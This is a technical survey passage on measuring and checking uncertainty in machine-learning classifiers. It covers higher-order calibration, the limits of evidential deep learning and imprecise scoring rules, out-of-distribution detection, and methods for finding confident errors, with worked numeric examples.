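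One of their tests used microscope images of tissue that may contain tumours. The classifier had learned from one hospital's images, and a tenth of the new images came from another hospital. With 200 to 2,000 labelled images, every method reached 90% coverage on average. Standard conformal prediction, with or without temperature scaling, fell well short of that on images where the classifier was unreliable. The audited versions covered more of those images, with sets of similar average size. Retraining the classifier produced overly large sets that barely distinguished easy images from hard ones.

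A second version of the method sorts inputs by audit score and guarantees coverage within each group. The guarantee is exact for groups defined by the audit model's own scores. For the groups that matter, those where the classifier is truly unreliable, Zhou and colleagues prove a weaker bound. Coverage in such a group is at least

1 − α − (1 + α) × (share of all cases sorted wrongly) / (share of cases in the group)

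If the unreliable group is a tenth of all cases and the audit model misclassifies 2% of cases, a 90% target guarantees only 68% coverage in that group. Smaller groups require a more accurate audit model, but they also have fewer labelled cases for it to learn from.

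## Extending calibration and scoring to uncertainty about the model

A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain on each of 100 days can check that figure by counting the days on which it rains. The statement "the chance is 50%, but the model behind that figure may be wrong" is harder to confirm by observation.

Suppose one large bag holds only fair coins and another holds trick coins, half with two heads and half with two tails. A forecaster who cannot tell the two kinds of trick coin apart gives every coin in both bags a 50% chance of landing heads. This forecast is perfectly calibrated for both bags. Nobody can improve on it for the fair coins, but someone who could recognise the trick coins would predict every toss of them correctly.

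If the forecaster sees only one toss per coin, half of the tosses come up heads whichever bag it is, so seeing more coins does not help tell the bags apart. Tossing each coin twice does, because the two tosses match half of the time with fair coins and always with trick coins. With fair coins, the chance of ten coins in a row giving matching tosses is 1 in 1,024.

### Higher-order calibration

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a general definition. In its version of the example, a model looks at X-rays and gives a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast. The scans may be truly ambiguous, or half may clearly call for a cast and half clearly not, and the model can't tell which are which. An independent opinion from a second doctor helps distinguish these cases, as the second toss did.

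A higher-order predictor outputs a second-order distribution for each case. It is higher-order calibrated if, across all cases that receive the same output, the distribution of true probabilities matches that output. Ordinary calibration requires only that their averages match. The right output puts all its weight on a probability of 0.5 for the fair bag, and half on 0 and half on 1 for the trick bag.

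If a predictor is higher-order calibrated, its aleatoric estimate equals the true noise averaged over the cases that receive the same output, and its epistemic estimate equals the true spread of probabilities among those cases. Ahdritz and colleagues prove this without any assumption about how the data arise, whereas the usual Bayesian guarantee requires the model family to contain the true model. Higher-order calibration can therefore be used to test an ensemble or a posterior even when the underlying model is misspecified.

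Nobody observes true probabilities, so the practical version uses k-snapshots, which are sets of k independent labels for the same case. A predictor is k-th-order calibrated if it predicts the right distribution of snapshots. With k = 1 this is ordinary calibration.

For yes-or-no outcomes, two labels are enough to split the uncertainty as the Brier score measures it. If a case has true probability p, two labels disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Averaging over cases with the same forecast gives

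p̄(1 − p̄) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

where p̄ is the average probability. The share of positive labels gives the left-hand side, and half the disagreement rate gives the first term on the right. Subtraction then gives the variance of the true probabilities.

In the earlier example, 100 forecasts of 80% were right 87% of the time on familiar inputs and 20% on unfamiliar ones. If every case in a group has the same probability, two labels for the same case disagree 24% of the time, compared with 32% if all 100 cases really had a probability of 80%. The variance of the probabilities is half the difference, 0.16 − 0.12 = 0.04, which is exactly how much the Brier score improved when the classifier gave the two groups separate forecasts. Second labels can therefore show how much a better model could improve the score, even before anyone knows what distinguishes the groups.

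Recovering the whole distribution takes many more labels. The gap between k-th-order calibration, which uses k labels per case, and full higher-order calibration is at most the number of classes divided by 2√k. Bringing this bound down to 0.1 takes 100 labels per case with two classes and 2,500 with ten.

The number of cases can also become large. To estimate the snapshot distribution to within ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

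N ≥ 2(M ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

cases for each distinct output, where M is the number of different snapshots that can occur. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, two classes and two labels need about 1,000 cases. Ten classes need about 8,200 cases with two labels, and nearly 13 million with ten.

These are worst-case figures, and Ahdritz and colleagues got useful results from far less data. They used 10,000 small photographs, each sorted into one of ten classes by at least 50 people, and treated the votes on each photograph as its true distribution. They calibrated an image classifier on half of the photographs and tested it on the rest. Its noise estimates became more accurate as k increased, with a clear benefit beyond k = 2, since they measured noise by entropy, for which two labels are not enough. The photographs with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty mostly showed objects from odd angles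 or in close-up, which people recognised easily. A better model might fix errors on these photographs. Those with the highest share of noise were mostly blurred or ambiguous.

The need for repeated labels rules out many applications, because each outcome, such as whether a patient recovers or whether a pedestrian steps into the road, supplies only one label.

The labels must also be independent. Suppose that either opinion is equally likely on every scan, but the second doctor copies the first doctor's opinion half of the time. The two opinions then agree on 75% of scans instead of 50%. An analyst who assumes independence would calculate a variance of 0.125 and attribute half of the uncertainty to the model, although no model could do better.

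### A test that uses one label per case

Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a criterion called epistemic calibration that needs only ordinary data. When cases are grouped by the entire second-order distribution the model outputs, the observed frequency of the outcome in each group must equal the mean of that group's distribution.

Hoarau's criterion is stricter than checking the mean forecast alone. Suppose an ensemble's average forecast is 80% for every case, but its members agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones, where the success rate is 20%. The criterion separates the two groups by the spread of the members' forecasts, which reveals the low success rate on unfamiliar inputs.

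Hoarau also proves that if a model passes, the spread carries no information about the outcome beyond what the mean provides. An ensemble whose disagreement predicts extra errors therefore fails, and its developers should use the disagreement to correct the average forecast.

However, the criterion does not test whether the spread has the right size. Hoarau restates it as a requirement that the variance of the members' predictions equal their average squared distance from the observed frequency r. For a prediction φ with mean φ̄,

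E[(r − φ)²] = Var(φ) + (r − φ̄)²

so the two sides differ only by the squared error of the mean. With the coins, a forecaster can put all the weight on 0.5, or half on 0 and half on 1, and either output passes for either bag. The criterion is a necessary condition for higher-order calibration, and the part it leaves out is the part that needs a second label.

In Hoarau's experiments, Bayesian logistic regression, which draws a straight boundary between classes, was almost perfectly calibrated in this sense on simulated data that suited it. On a standard set of photographs, only random forests did worse among the methods designed for such a test. The measure can therefore detect misspecification that distorts the mean. It also requires enough cases in each group, and the number of possible groups can grow exponentially with the size of the ensemble.

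### Why minimising a loss does not teach a model to doubt itself

Ensembles take a lot of compute, so some developers instead train a single network to output a second-order distribution directly, which is called evidential deep learning. The network learns by minimising a loss on ordinary labels. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) proved that, with the losses then in use, a network did not achieve a lower loss by reporting its uncertainty accurately.

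One common choice averages an ordinary loss over the network's output distribution Q. With the squared error for a label y, this gives

E_Q[(θ − y)²] = (θ̄ − y)² + Var_Q(θ)

where θ is a probability drawn from Q and θ̄ is its mean. The variance only adds to the loss, so the network does best by reducing it to zero. After seven heads in ten tosses, the best output is complete certainty that the coin's probability is 0.7. It would be the same after 7,000 heads in 10,000. The logarithmic loss has the same defect, as does any other convex loss.

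Developers counter this by adding a penalty for departing from a uniform distribution, multiplied by a constant λ. The penalty keeps some uncertainty in the network's output, but λ largely determines how much. If the penalty applies to every training case, as in the published methods, squared-error loss gives a standard deviation of about √(λ/2) for a fair coin. With λ = 0.01 that is 0.07, whether the training data contain ten tosses or ten million. With Bayesian updating from a uniform prior, the standard deviation would fall from 0.14 after ten tosses to 0.00016 after ten million.

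Bengs and colleagues also simulated ten tosses of a fair coin. With λ = 0.00001 the best output was a single point, and with λ = 10 it was almost uniform. A developer could reduce λ as data accumulate, but would then be setting the model's uncertainty by hand.

Their proofs cover only the losses proposed by then. A follow-up, *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), defines what a good loss would have to do. If each case's probability comes from a known second-order distribution, a strictly proper second-order score would give its best expected value only to a forecaster who reports that distribution.

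The two bags of coins show why no such score can exist with one label per case. Let S(Q, y) be any score for a report Q and a label y. Its expected value is

p̄ S(Q, 1) + (1 − p̄) S(Q, 0)

which depends on the true second-order distribution only through its mean p̄. Both bags have a mean of 0.5, so every report has the same expected score for the fair coins as for the trick coins. No score can then favour the right report for each bag. Two labels per case remove this particular obstacle, and developers can train a model to predict pairs of labels with an ordinary proper score.

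The deeper reason Bengs and colleagues give for their result is that the data contain no true value of a learner's doubt against which to check its report. A coin, for example, has a single probability of heads, however little anyone knows about it. Higher-order calibration avoids this objection by considering many cases at once. Among all the coins in a large collection that have shown seven heads in ten tosses, the true probabilities vary, and a forecaster can be right or wrong about their spread.

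*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Juergens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to regression and counts and found that the uncertainty measures are relative rather than absolute. Such a measure may still help to rank inputs for review, but a value of 0.2 does not correspond to any particular error rate.

### Predicting the error directly

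Instead of asking a model for its doubt, an analyst can measure its errors and train another model to predict them. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, short for direct epistemic uncertainty prediction, define epistemic uncertainty as excess risk:

excess risk at x = expected loss of the model at x − lowest expected loss that any model could achieve at x

With squared error, the excess risk is the squared distance between the model's prediction and the true mean. It includes error from misspecification, which an ensemble's variance leaves out.

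The analyst first runs the trained model on held-out cases and records its loss on each, then trains a second model to predict that loss from the input. Finally, the analyst subtracts an estimate of the noise from the predicted loss.

The flat line fitted to the parabola has an average squared error of 0.454 on held-out cases near x = 1. Subtracting the noise variance of 0.01 leaves 0.444, whose square root is the line's true error there, 0.67. At x = 0.58, where the line crosses the parabola, the same subtraction leaves zero.

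DEUP avoids the problem with second-order losses because its second model predicts held-out loss, which can be observed. But held-out loss alone does not separate ignorance from noise. A 50% forecast has a Brier penalty of 0.25 on every toss from either bag of coins. The noise is 0.25 for fair coins and zero for trick coins, so only the noise estimate distinguishes the two bags.

Lahlou and colleagues consider three ways to handle noise. In some simulations and engineering problems, the analyst knows there is none. In laboratory work, the analyst can often repeat a measurement at the same input and use the variance of the results. With two readings, the estimate is half their squared difference. If neither applies, the analyst can leave the noise in and treat the predicted loss as an upper bound on uncertainty about the model. This ranks inputs correctly if the noise is about equal everywhere,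 but otherwise it would lead engineers to investigate noisy inputs.

The second model can have the wrong form too. If an analyst used a straight line to predict the squared errors in the parabola example, symmetry would again make the line flat, at 0.099. The estimated excess would be 0.089 everywhere, which is right on average but implies the same error of 0.30 at x = 0.58 and at x = 1.

Held-out errors can be scarce while a system is still collecting data. Lahlou and colleagues point out that each newly labelled case is a fair test of the model as it was before that case arrived. Because the model keeps changing, they also give the error predictor information such as the amount of training data near the input and the model's variance. In their experiments, the input alone was not enough. A deployed system that receives quick feedback could collect errors in the same way, although errors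 from an old release may not reliably predict those of a new one.

### Calibration for sets of probabilities

A credal set states doubt as a range of admissible probabilities, so it needs its own form of calibration. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, defines interval forecasts as imprecisely calibrated if

Σ lower probabilities ≤ number of events that occur ≤ Σ upper probabilities

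An interval of 70% to 90%, forecast for 100 events, passes if between 70 and 90 of them occur. The classifier in the earlier example was right 80 times, so this interval would pass overall. It would also pass for the 90 familiar inputs, where the limits are 63 and 81 and the classifier was right 78 times. It would fail for the ten unfamiliar inputs, where the classifier was right only twice and the lower limit is seven.

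Höltgen notes that a forecaster who always gives the interval from 0 to 1 always satisfies the definition of imprecise calibration. The definition is still useful for decisions, because forecasts that satisfy it within each group of cases with the same stakes bound a user's total payoff. A cautious user can then choose the policy with the highest lower bound. When every forecast is the interval from 0 to 1, the lower bound is the payoff if every case goes wrong, and the upper bound is the payoff if every case goes right.

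For each input, an ensemble's credal set consists of all weighted averages of its members' predictions. *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations* (Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues, 2025) tests whether some choice of weights gives calibrated forecasts. The weights may vary by input, since one network may be better on some images and another on others.

They first train a small network to choose the weights, using data separate from the test cases. They then calculate the calibration error of the weighted forecast on the test cases. Even a calibrated forecast shows some error on a finite sample, so they also draw many sets of artificial labels from the weighted forecast, which is calibrated for those labels by construction, and calculate the error on each set. If the error on the real labels is larger than 95% of the errors on the artificial sets, the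 test rejects the ensemble at the 5% level.

Jürgens and colleagues measured the test's error rates on simulated data, where they knew the truth. Each of 100 runs used 400 test cases and another 400 to learn the weights. With two classes, the test rejected calibrated sets about as often as its significance level allows, and in some settings more often. The researchers attribute the excess to learned weights that were not quite the best for the test cases. An earlier version of the test rejected calibrated sets too rarely.

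With three of the four measures of calibration error, the test missed no uncalibrated set in the two-class simulations, even when the true probability was only just outside the set. (No misses in 100 runs is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3%.) It missed some with the fourth measure, which is kernel-based. With ten classes, the test generally missed fewer uncalibrated sets than the earlier version, but the kernel-based measure was unreliable.

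The true probabilities are unknown for real photographs, so the researchers could only compare methods. Whether an ensemble was judged well calibrated depended heavily on the measure of calibration error. The test rejected more often with 100 classes than with ten, and networks that use dropout, which randomly switches off units, came out less well calibrated than deep ensembles. Dropout had ranked among the best methods under Hoarau's criterion, though on simpler two-class tasks. A claim that one method has better-calibrated uncertainty therefore means little without the name of the test.

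A rejection implies that the set excludes the true probability for at least some inputs, but a pass is much weaker evidence that the set contains it. Suppose that two networks give 70% and 90% for every case in the example of 100 forecasts. Their equally weighted average, 80%, is calibrated, so the set should pass, even though the true probability for unfamiliar inputs is 20%, far below both forecasts.

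### Why no score rewards an honest interval

The interval from 0 to 1 passes every calibration test, so an evaluator must also reward precision. Proper scoring rules reward both calibration and precision for single probabilities. In 2012 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane published an impossibility result for such rules on intervals and other sets of probabilities, and several philosophers have since extended it. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proves a version with a short explanation.

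A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 60% can rank all reports by their expected score, but one who believes only that it is between 50% and 70% often cannot. One report may have a better expected score than another if the chance is 50% and a worse one if it is 70%. Singh and colleagues therefore call a score proper if an honest report does at least as well as any other under *every* probability in the forecaster's set.

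That requirement is too strong for any useful score. Suppose a forecaster knows nothing about whether it will rain and honestly reports a probability of 0 to 1. This report must score at least as well as any other both when rain is certain and when rain is impossible, so it must get the highest available score whether or not it rains. A forecaster who believes the probability is 60% must score at least as well, on average, by reporting 60% as by reporting 0 to 1, so a report of 60% must also get the highest score in both outcomes. The same argument applies to every other report that rules out neither outcome. All these reports therefore get the same score, which gives the forecaster no reason to choose the honest one.

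In Singh and colleagues' summary of earlier work, Seidenfeld and his co-authors found that a score must either weaken the incentive for honesty or let more precise forecasts dominate some imprecise ones, meaning that the more precise forecasts never do worse. Conor Mayo-Wilson and Gregory Wheeler pointed out that such compromises can reward false precision. Miriam Schoenfield showed that continuous scores either become trivial or fail to produce calibrated forecasts in natural decision problems.

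One reply is to accept the result, which the philosopher Jason Konek argues reflects something inherent in imprecision. Konek's scores include a setting for how much weight a forecaster gives to the best and worst cases. This makes the reports comparable, but the appropriate report then depends on the forecaster's attitude to risk as well as the evidence.

### Letting the decision-maker settle it

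Singh and colleagues reply that a forecast usually has a user, who needs a rule for turning the interval into a decision, such as averaging over it or preparing for the worst case. If the user announces this rule in advance and pays the forecaster a share of the resulting benefit, the forecaster can use the same rule to rank reports.

If the user's fixed rule is to act on the midpoint, a report of 60% leads to the same decision and payment as a report of 50% to 70%. Singh and colleagues prove that this kind of payment cannot make honest reporting strictly best under any fixed rule that respects unanimity, meaning a rule that never overturns a preference that holds under every probability in the set.

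Their solution is to choose the rule at random after the forecaster has reported. The user announces only the probabilities with which each rule might come up. In a simple version, the user draws a weight w between 0 and 1 and acts on

w × lower probability + (1 − w) × upper probability

The forecaster is supposed to apply the same w to their own beliefs when judging the payoff. If those beliefs range from 50% to 70% but the forecaster reports 60%, they expect to lose whenever w is not one half, because the user acts on 60% when the rule gives a different figure. If w is uniform between 0 and 1 and the forecaster is paid by the Brier score, the expected loss is 0.2²/12, or about 0.0033.

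This assumes that the user commits to paying according to a randomly drawn rule, even if they would always prefer to prepare for the worst. It also assumes that the forecaster can rely on the user's benefit function, and that different probabilities call for different actions under it. A car that can only brake or drive on does not meet this last condition, because any two reports above the braking threshold lead to the same action and the same pay.

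The assumption about the forecaster is even more important. The random draw has no effect on the weather, so suppose that the forecaster simply wants the highest average pay. If the true chance of rain is p, then on top of the unavoidable noise, the expected Brier penalties are

| Report | Expected excess penalty |
|---|---|
| 60% | (0.6 − p)² |
| 50% to 70% | (0.6 − p)² + 0.0033 |

The single figure does better whatever p is, which is the domination by more precise forecasts that Seidenfeld and his co-authors described. The scheme rewards honesty only for a forecaster who resolves their doubts by the user's rule. A developer could write such an objective for a machine forecaster, but training the forecaster on realised scores alone would push its intervals towards single points.

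### What each method assumes about future cases

All of these methods learn from past cases. Höltgen proves a bound on how often a sample of past cases would make a predictor look much better calibrated than it is. If a predictor's average calibration error is 0.2 over a whole population, at most about 10% of samples of 200 cases would show an error below 0.05. For samples of 500, at most about 0.4% would. The bound applies only if the past cases are like a random sample from a population that includes the future cases.

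Higher-order calibration also assumes that the mix of cases behind each output stays the same. In the example of 100 forecasts, a calibrated second-order output would give 90% weight to a probability of 0.87 and 10% to 0.20. If unfamiliar inputs rise to half of the cases, the two probabilities are still right but the weights are wrong. An interval from 0.20 to 0.87 would still contain the true probability of every case after that change, but it might not after a concept shift, which changes the probabilities.

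DEUP relies on future errors following the same pattern as the held-out ones. A score for imprecise forecasts assumes less, because it is designed only to elicit what the forecaster believes. It doesn't help if the forecaster's whole set of probabilities is wrong for future cases.

All of these methods also take the list of outcomes as given. If two people must each assign a digit to the page with the squashed bug, they will probably guess, and their guesses will seldom agree. A predictor calibrated on such pairs of labels would treat the bug as irreducible noise.

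## Finding unfamiliar inputs and confident errors

An operator who cannot add the squashed bug to a classifier's list of outcomes may still be able to notice that the page looks unlike the training pages. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. A detector scores how unfamiliar each input is, and the system flags inputs that score above a threshold. Detection misses many confident errors because they occur on inputs that look ordinary. People have to search for those errors among the decisions that seemed safe.

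### How detectors score an input

Most detectors reuse an existing classifier. The simplest treats low confidence in the classifier's top class (the maximum softmax probability) as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Confidence depends only on the differences between the logits, the classifier's raw scores for each class. With two classes, logits of 10 and 5 give a confidence of 99.3%, and so do logits of 2 and −3, although the second input scores lower for both classes. Other detectors therefore use the largest logit, or an "energy score" computed from the sum of the exponentials of all the logits.

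Another family of detectors uses the network's internal features, usually the numbers in the layer just before the logits. To compute the Mahalanobis distance, a developer records the average features μ_c of each training class c and the covariance Σ of the features around those averages. An input with features h then gets the score

s = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

This is the squared distance to the nearest class average, measured relative to the spread of the training cases in each direction. A deviation of 1 counts as 1 in a direction where the training cases have a standard deviation of 1, and as 100 where it is 0.1.

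Researchers test detectors on a mix of familiar inputs and inputs from another source. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. A second measure is the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones, which would also be 95% with random scoring.

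### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that both families measure the wrong thing. Output scores measure how unsure the classifier is about which of its labels to assign, and feature scores measure how unusual the input's features are, rather than the probability that the input came from a different source.

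A network trained to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart did so with 95% accuracy. When it was then shown dogs, the Mahalanobis distance separated them from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', since training had never required the network to distinguish the two. Another network, trained only on cars and trucks, classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it did real trucks.

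Training can remove information needed to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes neural collapse, a known tendency for the features of all images in a class to converge on the class average. This suits a classifier, but it discards differences that might have revealed an unfamiliar image.

Li and colleagues also tested how well the features of networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, distinguish familiar from unfamiliar images. They trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on the features of both kinds of image, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones in advance. Even the oracle could not fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from other classes. They call its remaining error irreducible for any method based on those features. That is slightly too strong, because a nonlinear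 classifier may separate some images that a linear one cannot.

Ordinary detectors did worse than the oracle, largely because they give weight to irrelevant features. When the researchers kept only the feature directions that worked best for a particular unfamiliar set, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But in one network, the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on two other sets, of textures and of plants and animals. A developer would need to know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect before choosing the directions.

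Output scores are unreliable for detecting unfamiliar inputs because they can be low for familiar inputs and high for unfamiliar ones. A familiar photograph that contains several objects often gets low confidence because several labels fit it, and output scores separated such photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Images of striped textures often got high confidence, and the scores detected them at close to chance. Across 14 networks and three unfamiliar sets, the maximum softmax probability threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar ones.

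At that rate, a detector can create a lot of work for little benefit. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, the detector flags about 34 of them, together with 495 familiar inputs, so only about one flag in 16 is correct.

However, a high acceptance rate is not always a fault. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another accepted about 95% of sentence pairs from a different dataset, about the same share as a random score would accept. That dataset uses the same three labels, so the model may have classified many of the pairs correctly. Flagging them would help only if the model made more mistakes on them than on familiar ones.

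### Ensembles, larger models and other remedies

Disagreement among an ensemble's members is a popular score for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because the members are expected to disagree about inputs far from the training data. Li and colleagues argue that this disagreement shrinks as familiar data accumulate, while unfamiliar inputs remain as common as before. In their test with an approximate Bayesian posterior, detection got worse as the training set grew, approaching the performance of a single network.

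Performance improves slowly with model size. The largest model tested, pretrained on internet-scale data, still accepted between 45% and 56% of ImageNet-OOD images, depending on the output score, compared with 77% to 82% for a much smaller network. Even the oracle had an error of more than 5% when using the largest model's features. Some other large models improved sharply because their pretraining data included the classes that were supposed to be unfamiliar.

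Developers can also train a classifier on outliers and reward it for spreading its probability evenly over the classes on those inputs. This improved detection on most of the datasets with new classes. But it cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar classes, which a deployed system usually needs to handle.

Adding an "other" class has the weakness that Rudner and Toner predicted. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network correctly put bottles and cans in that class, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups.

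Generative models seem more promising because they estimate how probable an input is under the training distribution. But by Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is unfamiliar are proportional to

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

and a generative model estimates only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar values that follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar values that follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data treats −2 as just as suspicious as 2, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Simply treating larger values as more suspicious gives 0.92, but nobody could learn that rule from the familiar data. In their image tests, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet failed badly at detecting textures and did fairly well on plants and animals.

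They recommend deciding first whether a system should keep working when its inputs change or flag the change. A hospital would usually want a classifier to work on images from a new scanner, and developers design networks to ignore such differences. They suggest pretraining on many classes to help detect new ones, and adding an "other" class only when its examples represent the inputs the system will receive. They also call for methods that estimate the probability that an input came from a different distribution, though this is more a research goal than a tool operators can use now.

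### What familiar data cannot teach

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar training data alone. They call detection learnable if the algorithm's error approaches that of the best available detector as data accumulate. The same guarantee must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar sources under consideration.

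Overlap between the two sources can make this impossible. Suppose the zip-code reader sometimes receives a handwritten letter O that looks exactly like a zero. The best policy is to accept these shapes if most of them are zeros and flag them if most are letters. A training set of digits is the same in both cases, so the reader cannot learn from it which policy is right.

Fang and colleagues express the problem as a condition. Let α be the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, and let R_in and R_out be a detector's error rates on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Learning requires

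min [(1 − α)R_in + αR_out] = (1 − α) min R_in + α min R_out

so some detector must do as well as possible on both kinds of input at once. If every input has the ambiguous shape, accepting them all gives no errors on zeros and flagging them all gives none on letters, so the right-hand side is zero. The left-hand side is the smaller of α and 1 − α.

Even when overlap is ruled out, detection is not always learnable. For ordinary fully connected networks, it is then provably learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has about 10^7,398 possible versions, so the theorem gives little practical assurance.

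They also find cases where detection is learnable, such as images that differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style, and conclude that developers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) adapts the theory to the measures that researchers commonly use and again finds that detection cannot be learned under some conditions. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several negative results become positive under a weaker, "non-uniform" guarantee, in which the amount of data needed can vary from case to case. However, a developer may not be able to calculate in advance how much data is enough.

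### Detectors in recent tests

The theorems concern guarantees, but a detector can work well on a particular problem without one. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tested a classifier that looks for signs of disease in recordings of brain activity. The classifier's performance fell almost to chance on unfamiliar recordings, and a generative detector was good at finding them. The classifier's confidence was unsuitable for finding them, but it did predict mistakes on familiar recordings, except at the highest confidence levels. The study therefore recommends using both scores.

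Some apparent failures are caused by errors in the tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark whose "unfamiliar" set included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper describes its finding as complementary to Li and colleagues' critique, since a faulty benchmark can be repaired, unlike missing features.

Other results support the critics. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on 264 tasks that involve predicting material properties, and every unsupervised detector had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance. At best, the detectors achieved 37% of the improvement that would come from withholding exactly the right predictions. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) drew its unfamiliar images from ImageNet's validation set. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, every supervised setup accepted most of the unfamiliar ones.

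Detectors can also stop working when the network's training method or the domain changes. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) applied 21 detectors to 56 networks that had the same architecture but different training methods. Many detectors that worked with standard training got worse with other methods, and a network's accuracy was a poor predictor of how well they worked. *SABRE* (2026) found that a leading detector fell below chance when the domain changed, even though the network stayed the same. Developers should therefore retest a detector after each release, using the kinds of unfamiliar input they expect. Even then, a low unfamiliarity score is weak evidence that an input is familiar.

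### Paying people to find confident errors

An operator can ask people to look for confident errors. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (Bennette, Maurer and Sisti, 2020) describes one such scheme, "Beat the Machine", which Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost introduced in 2015. Participants submitted cases that they expected a classifier to get wrong, and earned money for each mistake it made with high confidence.

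Participants can use knowledge that the model lacks, and they are not limited to logged cases. Someone could submit a page with a squashed bug on it even if the system had never received one. But the share of successful submissions is not an estimate of the system's error rate, because participants look for difficult cases.

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, automated the choice of cases, so people only have to label them. Their method starts with all the cases that the classifier assigned to one important class with more than 65% confidence. It groups cases with similar features and confidence, and describes each group by a short rule. People label one case from each group, and a bandit algorithm then chooses which group to sample next.

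At each step the algorithm picks the group with the highest value of

average payoff so far + √(2 ln(total checks) / checks in this group)

The second term favours groups with few checks. Suppose that, of 100 checks in total, one group has had 20, which found 6 errors, and another has had 4, which found none. If we ignore the cost of labels, the first group scores 0.30 + 0.68 = 0.98 and the second scores 0 + 1.52 = 1.52, so the next check goes to the second group. Lakkaraju and colleagues also discount older results, because each check removes a case from its group.

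One test used classifiers trained on photographs of black dogs and non-black cats, which encouraged the classifiers to rely on colour. The search concentrated on white and brown dogs that a classifier had labelled as cats, and rarely returned to a group of white cats. On this dataset it outperformed checking predictions at random, checking the least confident predictions, and two methods that looked for cases unlike the training data.

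The search assumes that confident errors cluster together and that the recorded features can distinguish the clusters. *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (Galici, Käser and colleagues, 2023) gives an invented example where the second assumption fails. A model learns that students who spend little time on course videos usually pass, because most past students already knew the material. It then confidently predicts that a struggling student who watches few videos will pass. The model has no record of prior knowledge, so grouping students by their recorded behaviour would put this student with others who do pass.

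### Errors that the confidence already predicts

Bennette and colleagues object that finding errors above a 65% threshold may reveal nothing new. If a classifier is calibrated, 30% of its predictions at 70% confidence should be wrong. They therefore compare the errors found with the number that the stated confidence predicts:

discovery ratio = errors found / Σ(1 − stated confidence)

If people check 50 predictions made with 80% confidence and find 10 errors, the ratio of actual to expected errors is 1. In the earlier example of 100 forecasts at 80% confidence, the classifier was calibrated overall, but it made eight errors on the ten unfamiliar inputs when the expected number was two, a ratio of 4.

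Bennette and colleagues ran five search methods 1,000 times each on three image datasets, with 50 checks per run. On two of the datasets, Lakkaraju and colleagues' method and a later competing method found errors at close to the predicted rate, about the same as random checks. On the third, both found errors at nearly twice the predicted rate, but so did random checks, because the classifier was overconfident in general.

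Their own method looks for predictions that are unusually easy to overturn. It measures how much an image must change before the classifier picks another label, and compares this with the typical change at the same confidence. People then check the images that needed unusually little change. On photographs of cats and dogs, this found errors at about four times the predicted rate after 20 checks and more than twice the predicted rate after 50. Many of the errors were dogs with light fur or on light backgrounds, which pointed to the bias the researchers had put into the training data by removing black cats.

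The objection is sound when the purpose is to find structural faults. It matters less to an operator who wants to correct serious mistakes, since errors need correcting even when the model's confidence implies that some will occur. A high confidence threshold also reduces the problem, because at 99% confidence only one error in 100 predictions is expected.

### Rules that outputs should obey

Engineers often know something about what correct outputs look like, even when they don't know the correct output in a particular case. In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) turn this knowledge into short programs that run alongside a model. For example, a car should not vanish from one video frame and return in the next, three vehicles should not occupy nearly the same space, and a car's camera and laser sensor should detect the same objects.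 In heart recordings, the diagnosis should not switch to another rhythm and back within 30 seconds.

Kang and colleagues wrote six such assertions, each in at most 60 lines of code. They then examined 50 random alerts from each one, and between 88% and 100% of the alerts were real errors by the model. (Even 50 correct alerts out of 50 are compatible with a true rate of about 94%.)

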